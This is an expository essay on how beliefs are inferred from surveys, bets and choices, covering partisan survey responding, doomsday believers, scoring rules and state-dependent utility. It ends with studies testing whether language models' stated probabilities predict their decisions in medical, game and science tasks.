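The last figure suggests that many partisans had no firm belief either way. Someone who knows she is guessing loses nothing by guessing in her party's favour, unless she could earn money by admitting that she doesn't know.

In 2015, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna published results from surveys, begun in 2004, that asked people about the economy. They scored each answer as approximately correct, an error that favoured the person's party, or an error that went against it. Some people could earn a bonus for correct answers, while others only saw a message urging them to answer correctly. Both groups made fewer errors that favoured their own party, and the bonus reduced these errors no more than the message did.

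That result makes it harder to say that money exposes a lie. Suppose a man who dislikes the president is asked whether unemployment has risen. He may say that it rose while knowing that it fell. Or he may have no idea, and reason that such a bad president must have made it worse. If something then prompts him to think more carefully, he may remember the new factory in his town and change his answer. In this second case he was sincere both times, and formed his judgement only when asked.

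To separate these two explanations, some researchers mention the payment only after people have read the question and presumably begun to form an answer. Others ask about something they can check against public records. After Republican politicians attacked voting by post in 2020, Enrijeta Shino and colleagues asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. Many Republicans whose records showed that they usually voted by post said that they voted in person. A few may have forgotten, but the rest are unlikely to have made an honest mistake.

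### Two photographs of a crowd

After President Trump claimed that his inauguration in January 2017 had drawn a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed Americans an unlabeled photograph of each event and asked which contained more people. One photograph shows a packed National Mall and the other shows large empty spaces, so hardly anyone could sincerely get the answer wrong. About 15% of Republicans chose the emptier one, compared with 4% of Democrats. The 4% is a rough estimate of how many people were careless or confused, so loyalty probably accounts for about 11 percentage points of the Republican figure.

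According to Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, the wrong answer is unlikely to be an honest mistake, because without the political controversy anyone who took the time to look would see which crowd was larger. Republicans with more interest in politics were especially likely to choose the emptier photograph. This makes sense if they were answering to show support for their side, because a person has to recognise the photographs to know which answer helps Trump. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding* (2024), later researchers repeated the study and again found that more Republicans than Democrats gave the wrong answer.

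These Republicans come close to lying, although they can hardly have expected to convince researchers who had seen the same pictures. But 85% of Republicans gave the correct answer. We can't use the 15% figure to estimate how many partisans are insincere about other things, because people may be more willing to give a false answer when the truth is less obvious, and they are certainly more likely to believe one.

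### What later surveys found

Researchers have found much less insincerity about more serious claims. Graham and Yair (2023) studied Republicans who said that Trump lost the 2020 election because of fraud. They used several methods, including paying people for correct predictions of future events, whose outcomes nobody could look up, and found little sign that people were misreporting their beliefs. But only about half of those who endorsed the claim were confident of it, and the rest were making an uncertain guess. The confident ones gave the same answer when asked again later, unlike many people who endorse false political claims.

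Fahey (2022), in *The Big Lie*, also tried to get people to answer accurately about the 2020 election. One of his methods was to let them express their feelings first by answering a different question that they might have preferred, but this made their answers more partisan. Erik Nisbet and colleagues interviewed people in eight waves during and after the same election, and included falsehoods that the researchers had invented. If partisans endorse any claim that suits their side, they should endorse these too. *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from Northwestern's CCPP, reports that endorsements of the invented claims were relatively rare.

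After Trump won again in 2024, Democrats and Republicans abruptly swapped views of the economy, which had not changed nearly as fast. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* describes a study in which Matthew Graham found that the shift mostly reflected what people believed, rather than exaggeration to support their party.

Graham has since reanalysed the original data from 44 American studies, with about 250,000 answers. The effect is real but modest, as the title of PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* indicates. On average, the two parties' answers differed by 19% of the length of the scale, and by 14% when researchers tried to discourage partisan answers. Paying for correct answers reduced the difference by about a third, well below the reduction Bullock and colleagues found. Graham also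 expected strong partisans and educated people to change their answers most, because they have more reason to cheer and know better which answers help their party, but neither group clearly did. He concluded that some people misreport what they think, but that researchers still know little about how often this explains the effect.

The remaining 14% does not measure sincere belief, because a dollar may be too little to overcome someone's loyalty. A payment large enough to overcome it may lead people to look up the answer, or to say what they think the researcher believes.

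Even if we could remove every insincere survey answer, we still wouldn't know what people will do. Some political scientists have called the evidence of cheering good news for democracy, since voters who know the truth can act on it. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, doubt this. A man who says an election was stolen without meaning it is speaking out of loyalty, and the same loyalty may lead him to join a protest. Graham answers that the man still shouldn't count as a believer just because he behaves like one. Definitions of belief in terms of action support Graham if we look at the man's other choices, because he would march with sincere believers but wouldn't bet his savings that a recount would find fraud.

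### Five dollars before the end of the world

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted that Judgment Day would come on May 21, 2011. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers, shortly before that date, offered some of his followers a series of choices between $5 right away and a larger sum after May 21. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but do not set a date. Only about fifty people took part.

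On average, the Adventists were willing to wait a few weeks for about $7. Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when they could have waited for $500.

We can use these choices to estimate how sure the followers were. Let p be a follower's credence that she will still be able to use the money after May 21. If we ignore the delay, the later sum is worth 500p to her, so she should take the $5 only if p is below 0.01. The Adventists' choices let us allow for the delay. If $7 later is worth $5 now, then $500 later is worth about $357 now, and p must be below 5 ÷ 357, or about 0.014. So a follower who refused $500 was more than 98% sure that money would soon be useless to her.

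This is good evidence that a professed belief controlled a choice, because the comparison deals with the obvious alternative explanations. Nearly everybody wants more money, and the Adventists were also religious and had the same reasons to be impatient or to doubt that the researchers would come back and pay. The two groups differed mainly in what they said about May 21, and their choices differed as we would expect from those statements. A few cents or a raffle ticket was enough to change many partisans' survey answers, but multiplying the later payment by a hundred hardly affected the followers' choices.

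A defender of religious credence could argue that followers turned down the $500 out of loyalty. Someone who takes the money admits to a stranger that she expects to be alive to spend it in June. A devoted follower might refuse any amount for that, as she might refuse to be paid to spit on a Bible, however unsure she was of the date. Loyalty and near-certainty would both make her indifferent to the size of the payment, so to tell them apart, the researchers could have offered a choice that didn't mention the prophecy, such as a large discount on a summer bus pass. A follower who cared only about loyalty might buy the pass, but one who expected the world to end would not.

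Some followers had already made such choices without a researcher watching. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning of May 21. He may also have wanted to show his devotion, but few people would spend their retirement savings on that if they expected to need the money.

Van Leeuwen can count Fitzpatrick among the true believers, and people who answer a preacher's call to prepare for a particular day are hardly typical of churchgoers. Levy can point out that the prophecy was easy to act on because it included a date and a description of what would happen. Anyone who believed it could work out that money payable in June was worthless. The Adventists' belief that Christ will return some day doesn't affect a choice about the next few weeks, so they could be completely convinced of it and still wait for the $7.

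## Inferring beliefs from choices

The estimate that Camping's followers were more than 98% sure came from what they did with $5, not from anything they said. Statisticians and economists often infer beliefs this way. Their methods go back to Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage, who each worked out how to infer a person's credences from her preferences among bets.

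Inferring beliefs from choices is difficult because, as Chisholm pointed out, choices also depend on what people want. A man who won't fly to a wedding may doubt that the plane is safe, or he may not much want to go.

### From bets to credences

In de Finetti's method, from the 1930s, a person's credence that it will rain is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if it rains. De Finetti also showed that someone whose prices break the laws of probability can end up with a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. For example, if she pays 60 cents for a bet on rain and 60 cents for a bet against it, she spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather.

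Ramsey thought betting was a sound but inexact way to measure belief. An extra dollar means less to a person the more she already has. Some people enjoy gambling and others hate it. The offer of a bet may even change a person's opinion, since someone keen to take the other side may know something. Ramsey therefore measured how much a person values the prizes before drawing any conclusion about her credences.

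Suppose a woman has a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, and the least she would sell it for is $25. By de Finetti's method, her credence in rain is 0.25. Ramsey would first look for an event that she doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. We can tell that she considers it so if she doesn't mind whether she wins the $100 on heads or on tails. Suppose she would sell a ticket on the coin for $25 too. For her, then, $25 is halfway in value between nothing and $100. If we give nothing a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, $25 has a utility of 0.5. Her credence in rain, p, must make the rain ticket worth the same:

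p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.5

So her credence is 0.5, twice what the price suggested. She is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a smaller certain sum to a gamble that pays more on average. We can use other coin tosses to find the utilities of other sums. For example, a sum she values as much as a toss between $25 and $100 has a utility of 0.75.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage inferred a person's credences from her choices between bets with the same prize. Suppose she can win $100 either if it rains or if a fair coin lands heads. If she picks rain, her credence in rain is above 0.5. If she would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, her credence in rain is below 0.75. Bets on more tosses narrow the range further. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because each bet pays either $100 or nothing. Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet certain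 consistency conditions, only one set of credences can represent her as maximising expected utility, provided that a prize is worth the same to her whichever event brings it.

### Paying for accurate answers

A long series of bets takes time, so researchers often ask people for a probability and pay them according to its accuracy. An obvious payment rule encourages exaggeration. Suppose a report of r earns r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't. A man whose credence is 0.7 expects 58 cents from reporting 0.7 but 70 cents from reporting 1.

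A scoring rule is proper if a person who wants the highest expected score does best by reporting her actual credence. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, on which a report of r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is 0.7 can expect the following:

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
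| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

For any credence p and report r, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the expected score is highest when r equals p. But small departures from honesty lower it very little, by only 0.01 for a report that is ten percentage points off.

If the score is in dollars, risk aversion again distorts the report. A report of 0.5 earns 75 cents whatever happens, which will tempt a cautious person. If her utility is the square root of her payment and her credence is 0.7, her best report is about 0.65. In 2013 Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed the binarized scoring rule, which avoids this by making the score the person's chance of winning a fixed prize. Since she can only win or lose, she should report her credence if she wants the best chance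 of winning, however cautious she is.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people behave as this theory predicts. They told students in Pittsburgh the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, so it was clear what an honest report would be. They then asked the students to report that chance, with an $8 prize at stake. The instructions told everyone that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw exactly how each report would affect their chances of winning, while a second group saw no such figures.

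The group with the figures gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the group without them. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The false reports from the group with the figures tended towards 50%.

This is tempting because it only slightly lowers a student's overall chance of winning. When the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead lowers her chance from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Her overall chance falls from 84% to 83%. One participant wrote that reporting 50% would win three times in four whichever urn came up, and mostly reported that. When Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without mentioning beliefs, most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance.

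These distortions can change the conclusion of a study. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment on why fewer women than men choose to compete in a tournament. Among students who saw no figures, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who performed equally well, and this gap in confidence explained part of the gap in competing. Among those who saw the figures, the gap in confidence was only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance, and explained none of the gap in competing. Each group had only about 70 students, but the first result matches the original experiment, which used a simpler question.

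*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. One remedy it suggests is to ask a person only which outcome she thinks most likely, and pay her if she is right. The answer doesn't show how likely she thinks that outcome is, but she has no way to hedge.

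### The same choice from different beliefs

Suppose two women each carry an umbrella, and the inconvenience counts as a loss of 1. The first has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain and would lose 4 by getting wet. The second has a credence of only 0.1 but would lose 20, because she is on her way to an interview in her only suit. Without an umbrella, each has an expected loss of 2 (0.5 × 4 and 0.1 × 20). We learn no more by finding the greatest inconvenience each would accept, because that is also 2 for both.

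A money bet would separate them if a dollar were worth the same to them in any weather. The first woman should then pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the second only 10 cents. But the second woman may badly need money for a taxi if it rains and hardly need it otherwise, so she might pay more than 10 cents. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world the person is in.

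Suppose everything that happens to the second woman in the rain has five times the utility it has for the first, and everything that happens to her in dry weather has five-ninths of it:

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Loss from getting wet | 4 | 20 |
| Value of $1 if it rains | 1 | 5 |
| Value of $1 if it stays dry | 1 | 5/9 |
| Expected loss without an umbrella | 2 | 2 |
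| Expected value of a $1 ticket on rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of a $1 ticket on dry weather | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Carrying the umbrella is now more of a nuisance to her when it rains than when it is dry, but it still lowers her expected utility by 1. The two women will make the same choice in every decision that depends on the weather. The expected-utility formula multiplies each credence by a utility, so we can always lower one and raise the other to match.

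Savage's theorem can't separate the two women either. Because their preferences are identical, the second meets his conditions if the first does, and his method then gives both a credence of 0.5. That figure is wrong for the second woman, whose choices don't reveal that his proviso about prizes is false for her.

The mathematician Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a 1971 letter. A man loves his wife, who is about to have an operation. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can choose to win $100 if she survives or $100 if a coin lands heads. He prefers to bet on her survival, since money would mean little to him if she died. Savage's method implies that he thinks she is more likely to live than to die. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious, but that he was prepared to live with it until something better came along.

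If we assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, we get a unique answer again. One can defend this assumption by describing outcomes more fully. Winning $100 with his wife alive and winning $100 as a widower are different outcomes, and each may have a fixed value. But Savage's method compares bets that attach the same outcome to different events, and no bet can make the man a widower if his wife survives.

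Another solution is to offer prizes whose value doesn't depend on the event. This works well for coloured balls in an urn, but badly for illness, war or a bridge that the person crosses. If the woman at the river bet that the footbridge would collapse under her, she probably wouldn't be able to enjoy the winnings. We would learn more about her beliefs from a bet that it would collapse one night with nobody on it.

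Edi Karni and other economists have proposed asking people how they would choose if they knew the probabilities. If the second woman with an umbrella knew that the chance of rain was one half, she would accept a burden of up to 10 to stay dry, whereas the first would still stop at 2. From these answers we can work out how much each minds getting wet, and then their actual credences. However, this method relies on what people say they would do in an imaginary situation, and the point of using choices was to avoid relying on what people say.

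Some people's choices don't fit any set of credences. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. They seem to dislike bets with unknown odds. Someone who feels this way may have no exact credence in black for a bet to reveal.

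### Whether people act on the beliefs they state in games

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and also ask people what they believe. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games against an opponent. Each player had three options and stated how likely the opponent was to choose each of his. A player's best response to her stated belief is the option with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities.

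Players chose the best action given their stated beliefs just over half the time, compared with the third of the time expected from random choice. They also seemed to think harder about strategy when they stated their beliefs than when they chose. This resembles fragmentation, in that a player may work out what her opponent will do when asked to predict it, but not use that reasoning when she chooses her own move.

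People's choices fit their stated beliefs more often in some other games. In Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (2009), 67.2% of choices in ten three-option games were best responses to the players' stated beliefs. Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (2024) lists seven earlier studies with rates from 52% to 89%. The highest rate comes from games with only two options, where choosing at random would give 50%.

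These figures depend on what we assume the players want. A player who dislikes risk, or who doesn't want her opponent to win nothing, may have good reason to choose an option that pays her less on average. Wolff and Folli ran an experiment that largely avoids this problem. Their 55 participants faced 24 tasks, and in each they chose one of four boxes. They won €7 if their box differed from the one a randomly selected person had picked in an earlier experiment. They then reported how likely that person was to have picked each box. They could win only €7 or nothing, so their attitude to risk shouldn't have mattered, and their choice couldn't affect the other person's winnings. They should therefore have chosen the box they thought that person was least likely to have picked.

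When a report singled out one box as least likely, participants had chosen that box 68.4% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so their reports were clearly related to their choices, but the two disagreed nearly a third of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that people often have no settled estimate. In their example, a colleague offers to bet you a bottle of wine on a football match. In the excitement of the conversation you give your team a 60% chance of winning, but on the way home you remember that one of its best scorers is injured and lower your estimate to 33%. On this view, a person draws an estimate from a range of possible ones each time she needs one, so she may base a choice on one estimate and report another.

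Random error in choices and reports can make people look more inconsistent than we might expect. Suppose a person's choice between two options and her report about them each depend on an independent draw, which favours the wrong option with probability e. The choice and the report agree if both draws are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If e is 0.2, this probability is 0.68, so the choice and report of a person who goes wrong one time in five on each task will disagree about one time in three.

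Participants had also seen up to 360 of the earlier choices before making their own. Wolff and Folli expected that more information would make them more consistent, but overall it made no difference. Their explanation, developed to account for this result, is that information should steady a person's estimates if it agrees with what she already thought and unsettle them if it conflicts. The data fit this pattern, but they give the explanation only limited support because it was designed after the result. A later experiment is better evidence. The researchers asked for each estimate twice, seven seconds apart, and people often gave different answers the second time.

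So some of the gap between reports and choices may come from a single state of mind that fluctuates, with no separate belief behind the choices. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people's predictions were more sophisticated than their moves. Random variation shouldn't produce that difference, so something more systematic must explain it.

Asking people for their beliefs can also change how they play, as Ramsey feared. In *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, Rutstrom and Wilcox found this effect in a repeated game where each player tries to outguess the other. It appeared only in the early rounds, and only among players whose own payoffs were very unequal.

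### Investors

Laboratory prizes are small, so participants may not bother to work out their best response. People have a better reason to act on their beliefs when their retirement savings are at stake. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) compared what clients of the investment company Vanguard expected from the stock market with how they invested.

Portfolios raise the same problem as umbrellas. In Robert Merton's standard model of 1969, an investor should put the following share of her money into stocks:

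share = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ is the return she expects from stocks, r is the return on a safe investment, γ is how strongly she dislikes risk, and σ is how much she expects stock returns to vary, measured by their standard deviation. Suppose σ is 0.2. An investor who expects stocks to beat the safe investment by 4 percentage points and has a γ of 2 should hold half her money in stocks, and so should an investor who expects 8 points and has a γ of 4. We can't tell from their portfolios which is more optimistic, so it helps to ask them what returns they expect.

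Giglio and colleagues matched 46,419 survey answers from Vanguard investors, given between February 2017 and June 2020, to the investors' accounts. The average respondent had about $520,000 with Vanguard. Investors who expected a return one percentage point higher over the next year held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. Merton's formula, with a σ of 0.2 and a γ of 4, predicts a difference of about 6 percentage points. The researchers likewise estimated that the actual difference was about a tenth of what the usual versions of the model imply.

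Careless answers explain part of the shortfall. When the researchers left out the roughly 10% of answers that predicted a loss or a gain of more than 15%, the link became almost 70% stronger. But they concluded that errors in measuring beliefs were not the main reason for the weak link. An investor who paid attention to her portfolio, traded often, was confident in her forecast and held a tax-advantaged retail account would respond about three times as strongly as the average investor, which is close to what the model predicts.

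The timing of trades also helps explain the weak link. Giglio and colleagues found that changes in an investor's expectations did little to predict when she would trade, but when she did trade, they helped predict whether she bought or sold stocks, and how much. An investor who becomes more pessimistic in March may not look at her account until June, so her portfolio in April would still reflect her earlier expectations.

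The survey probably makes the link look stronger than it is among investors in general. About 2.5% to 4% of people answered when Vanguard first contacted them, and those who answered logged in and traded more than those who didn't. Even among them, expected returns one standard deviation higher went with a stock share only 0.16 standard deviations higher. That is close to the average correlation of 0.17 between beliefs and behaviour that Granados Samayoa and Albarracín reported.

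### Using bets and reports together

A bet depends on what the person believes, but also on what she wants, how she feels about risk and whether she trusts the person offering it. A report of her belief also depends on how she understands the question, what comes to mind and how the researcher pays her. *Eliciting beliefs is a difficult task* (2022), a blog post on the work of Danz and colleagues, mentions the view among psychologists that people may not represent the world in precise probabilities at all, in which case there would be no exact number for a bet or a report to reveal.

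If we have both a person's stated belief and her choices, we can use each to fill gaps in the other. Suppose a woman reports a credence of 0.1 in rain and will accept at most 2 units of inconvenience to carry an umbrella. If her report is accurate, getting wet must be as bad for her as 20 units of inconvenience. We couldn't work that out from her choice alone, or from her report alone, since it covers only how likely she thinks rain is.

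But this doesn't test her report. If she had said 0.5, we would have concluded that getting wet has a disutility of 4 for her, and that would have fitted her choice equally well. If we know nothing about her utilities, a single report and a single choice can hardly ever conflict.

To test the report, we need to see how her choices change when it does. Suppose a new forecast leads her to raise it from 0.1 to 0.3. If getting wet still has a disutility of 20 for her, she should now accept a disutility of up to 6 to avoid it. If she still refuses to go above 2, either she now minds getting wet less or the credence she reports isn't the one that guides her choice. We don't have to know how much she minds getting wet, only that she minds it as much as before. With enough reports and choices, researchers can check whether any stable set of utilities fits them all, without assuming particular utilities.

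The neighbour could try this with the woman at the river. He would ask her how likely the footbridge is to collapse while she is on it, and the longest detour she would make to avoid it. Then he would show her a second inspection report and ask about the risk again. Suppose her new estimate is a tenth of the first. If her estimate guides her route, and each extra minute bothers her about equally, the longest detour she would make should also shrink to about a tenth of its original length. He would have to check this by watching which way she walks when roadworks make the detour longer, because her answer about the detour is also only a stated view.

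## Testing language models' reported beliefs against their decisions

If the neighbour keeps asking the woman at the river about the footbridge, she will remember her earlier answers and may start choosing her route to match them. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can avoid this problem. They can ask a model how likely something is, then open a new conversation without that answer in it and ask for a decision that depends on the same likelihood. They can also repeat both questions thousands of times. But they can learn about belief this way only if a program's outputs can be evidence that it believes something.

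### Judging belief by the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel classes his own account of belief, along with Dennett's and Davidson's, as a form of superficialism. All three define belief by facts near the surface, such as how a person acts, rather than by the mechanisms that produce them. He compares belief to a personality trait. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but anyone with the same tendencies would also be an extravert, even if her brain worked differently.

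Superficialists disagree about what counts as the surface. A language model could have beliefs if only behaviour counts and producing text is enough, but not if belief also requires moving around in the world. Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the surface, so for him a program without experiences is at best an in-between case. He expects a long debate about machine consciousness, and proposes the word belief* for a state that is like belief but need not involve consciousness. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it gives that answer when asked, relies on it in other answers, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps to it until it is given contrary evidence.

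Schwitzgebel thought that the models of March 2025 met these conditions on matters of common knowledge, but not in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a test that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed in the spirit of Dennett. By this test, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

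This test may look too easy to pass. If a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 90% and advises against testing him, we can say that it wants the disease to go unnoticed. If it then recommends a test for another patient who seems just as ill, we can say that it wants only the first man's disease to go unnoticed. In a blog post, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder accepts that we can explain any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. He concludes that we need a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs, statements and actions should fit together. People never fully meet such standards, so a useful test has to allow for some irrationality, but not all of it.

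### Two tests that don't require known utilities

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed two conditions that a model's reports should meet if they describe the beliefs behind its decisions. The conditions are one way to apply Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's requirement that a model use what it believes.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients. In separate conversations, it diagnoses heart disease in 40 of them and not in the other 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 turn out to have the disease, the rate is 30% in both groups, and the diagnoses add no information to the reports. But if 20 of the 40 and only 10 of the 60 have it, the diagnoses separate the sick from the healthy better than the reports do, so they reflect information missing from the reports. The reports are sufficient, in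 the statistical sense, if the diagnoses contain no further information about who has the disease.

A sufficient report doesn't have to be accurate. If the true rate were 20% in both groups, the model would have overestimated the risk, but its report would still pass.

The researchers can apply this test without knowing what the model wants. A model that cares mostly about missed cases might diagnose everyone whose risk it puts above 10%, one that cares mostly about false alarms might wait for 80%, and either might choose partly at random. But none of this would help it pick out the sick from among patients it considers equally likely to be sick. Yamin and colleagues do have to assume that the value of a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis and whether the patient is ill. If a model could have a separate wish about each patient, any decision could be explained as what it wanted, as with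 the man whose kidney disease it supposedly wants to hide.

A model that reported and diagnosed at random would also pass, because neither output would tell us anything about the patients. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require the model's choices to shift in order as its reported probability rises. With two options, this means that it should become steadily more willing to diagnose the disease. In their study the model could also decline to make a diagnosis, and it might reasonably do so most often when the reported risk is in the middle of the range. To allow for this, they give each option a number, d, for how much more valuable that option is when the patient is ill than when he is well. The average of these numbers over the model's choices should rise with the report:

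m(p) = Σ q<sub>a</sub>(p) × d<sub>a</sub>

Here q<sub>a</sub>(p) is how often the model chooses option a when it reports p. The figures in this table are invented, with d set at 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for declining and 1 for "ill":

| Reported risk | "Healthy" | Declines | "Ill" | Average, m(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.35 |
| High | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.825 |

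The model declines more often at first and then less often, but the average rises throughout. Again, the researchers don't need to know the model's utilities. They search for values of d that make the average rise, and the model fails only if none exist.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged 200 cases in each of four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of sufficiency. To see how much the reports had left out, the researchers used the reports alone, and then the reports and decisions together, to predict who was ill. Adding the decisions reduced the error by an average of about 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning. In nine of the 16 combinations,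 choices clearly shifted in order as the reports rose. Six more were compatible with this pattern, and Llama on fever clearly violated it.

A report can fail the test of sufficiency even when the model withholds nothing. Suppose a model's estimate for a patient varies slightly between conversations, as Wolff and Folli think people's estimates do. A decision from another conversation then reflects a second estimate for the same patient, and two estimates usually give more information than one.

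Passing both tests would also leave some doubt about whether a model reports what it believes. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes, its decisions look just like those of some nearly rational agent who believes what the model reports. But suppose a model halved every estimate before reporting it. Patients with the same estimate would still get the same report, and those with higher estimates would get higher reports, so the model would pass. Halved reports or a greater concern about missed cases could explain its decisions equally well, just as different beliefs and utilities could explain why the two women carried umbrellas.

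The researchers also checked whether the reports follow the rule of probability that Wyer and Goldberg used to predict people's ratings. For example, a model's estimate of the overall risk of diabetes should be consistent with its estimates for patients who exercise and for those who don't. The models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the other tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. So a model's reports can be a fairly good guide to its decisions without forming a coherent set of probabilities.

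### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model has a single hidden degree of belief about each case, between 0 and 1, and that each of its answers reflects this number imperfectly. If so, they should be able to estimate the number from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

The researchers asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases came from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. The second domain was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was a particular player's role. In the scientific cases, the models had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

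Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of these decisions came with a rule, which the researchers expressed in three ways. For a patient, the versions might be:

- Screen him if his chance of kidney disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or refuse a bet that wins 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 if he doesn't.
- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm.

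Someone who wants the best average result should switch from no to yes at the same credence in all three. If p is her credence that the patient is ill, the bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third. In the version with costs, the expected cost is 2p for not screening and 1 − p for screening. Screening has the lower expected cost when 1 − p is less than 2p, which is also when p is above one third. So at a credence of 0.4 she should say yes in all three. The bet then has an expected gain of 0.2 points, and screening has an expected cost of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for not screening. Replacing the 2 with 4, 9 or 19 lowers the threshold to 20%, 10% or 5%.

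A single number could encode any pattern of answers if the code were complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder required that a higher hidden number always make a "yes" more likely. They fitted this relationship to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated the hidden number from the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions and predicted the answers to the probability questions.

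The researchers measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the strongest models and much lower for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions also remained accurate on a domain or a type of rule that the researchers had not used for fitting.

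In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, so if all the answers together gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93%. Asking a strong model for a probability therefore provides most of the information needed to predict its decisions in tasks like these.

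Weaker models responded differently to the three versions of each rule, and often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this reasonable. The differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined closely on this point. It switched from no to yes at confidence levels close to the thresholds in its instructions.

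High concordance on one narrow task is weak evidence of belief, so a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk from age and blood pressure and compared it with a threshold would also do very well. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* would require a model to use its estimate in other answers too, such as what it tells the patient's family. As with Dennett's lectern, we gain nothing by calling the spreadsheet a believer, because we already know its formula. We have no such formula for predicting how a language model will treat a patient, vote in a game and judge an experiment, so describing it in terms of belief tells us more.

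The "decisions" in this study are also answers to questions, since the model recommends screening but no one acts on the recommendation. The prompts ask for reasoning first, so a model may estimate the probability again and apply the rule it was given. This still uses the estimate, but in a fairly undemanding way.

### Betting, searching and giving way

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between what models report and what they do. They measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking for a number, by looking at the probability a model gave to answering "true" rather than "false", or by taking 100 answers to the same question and counting how many agreed.

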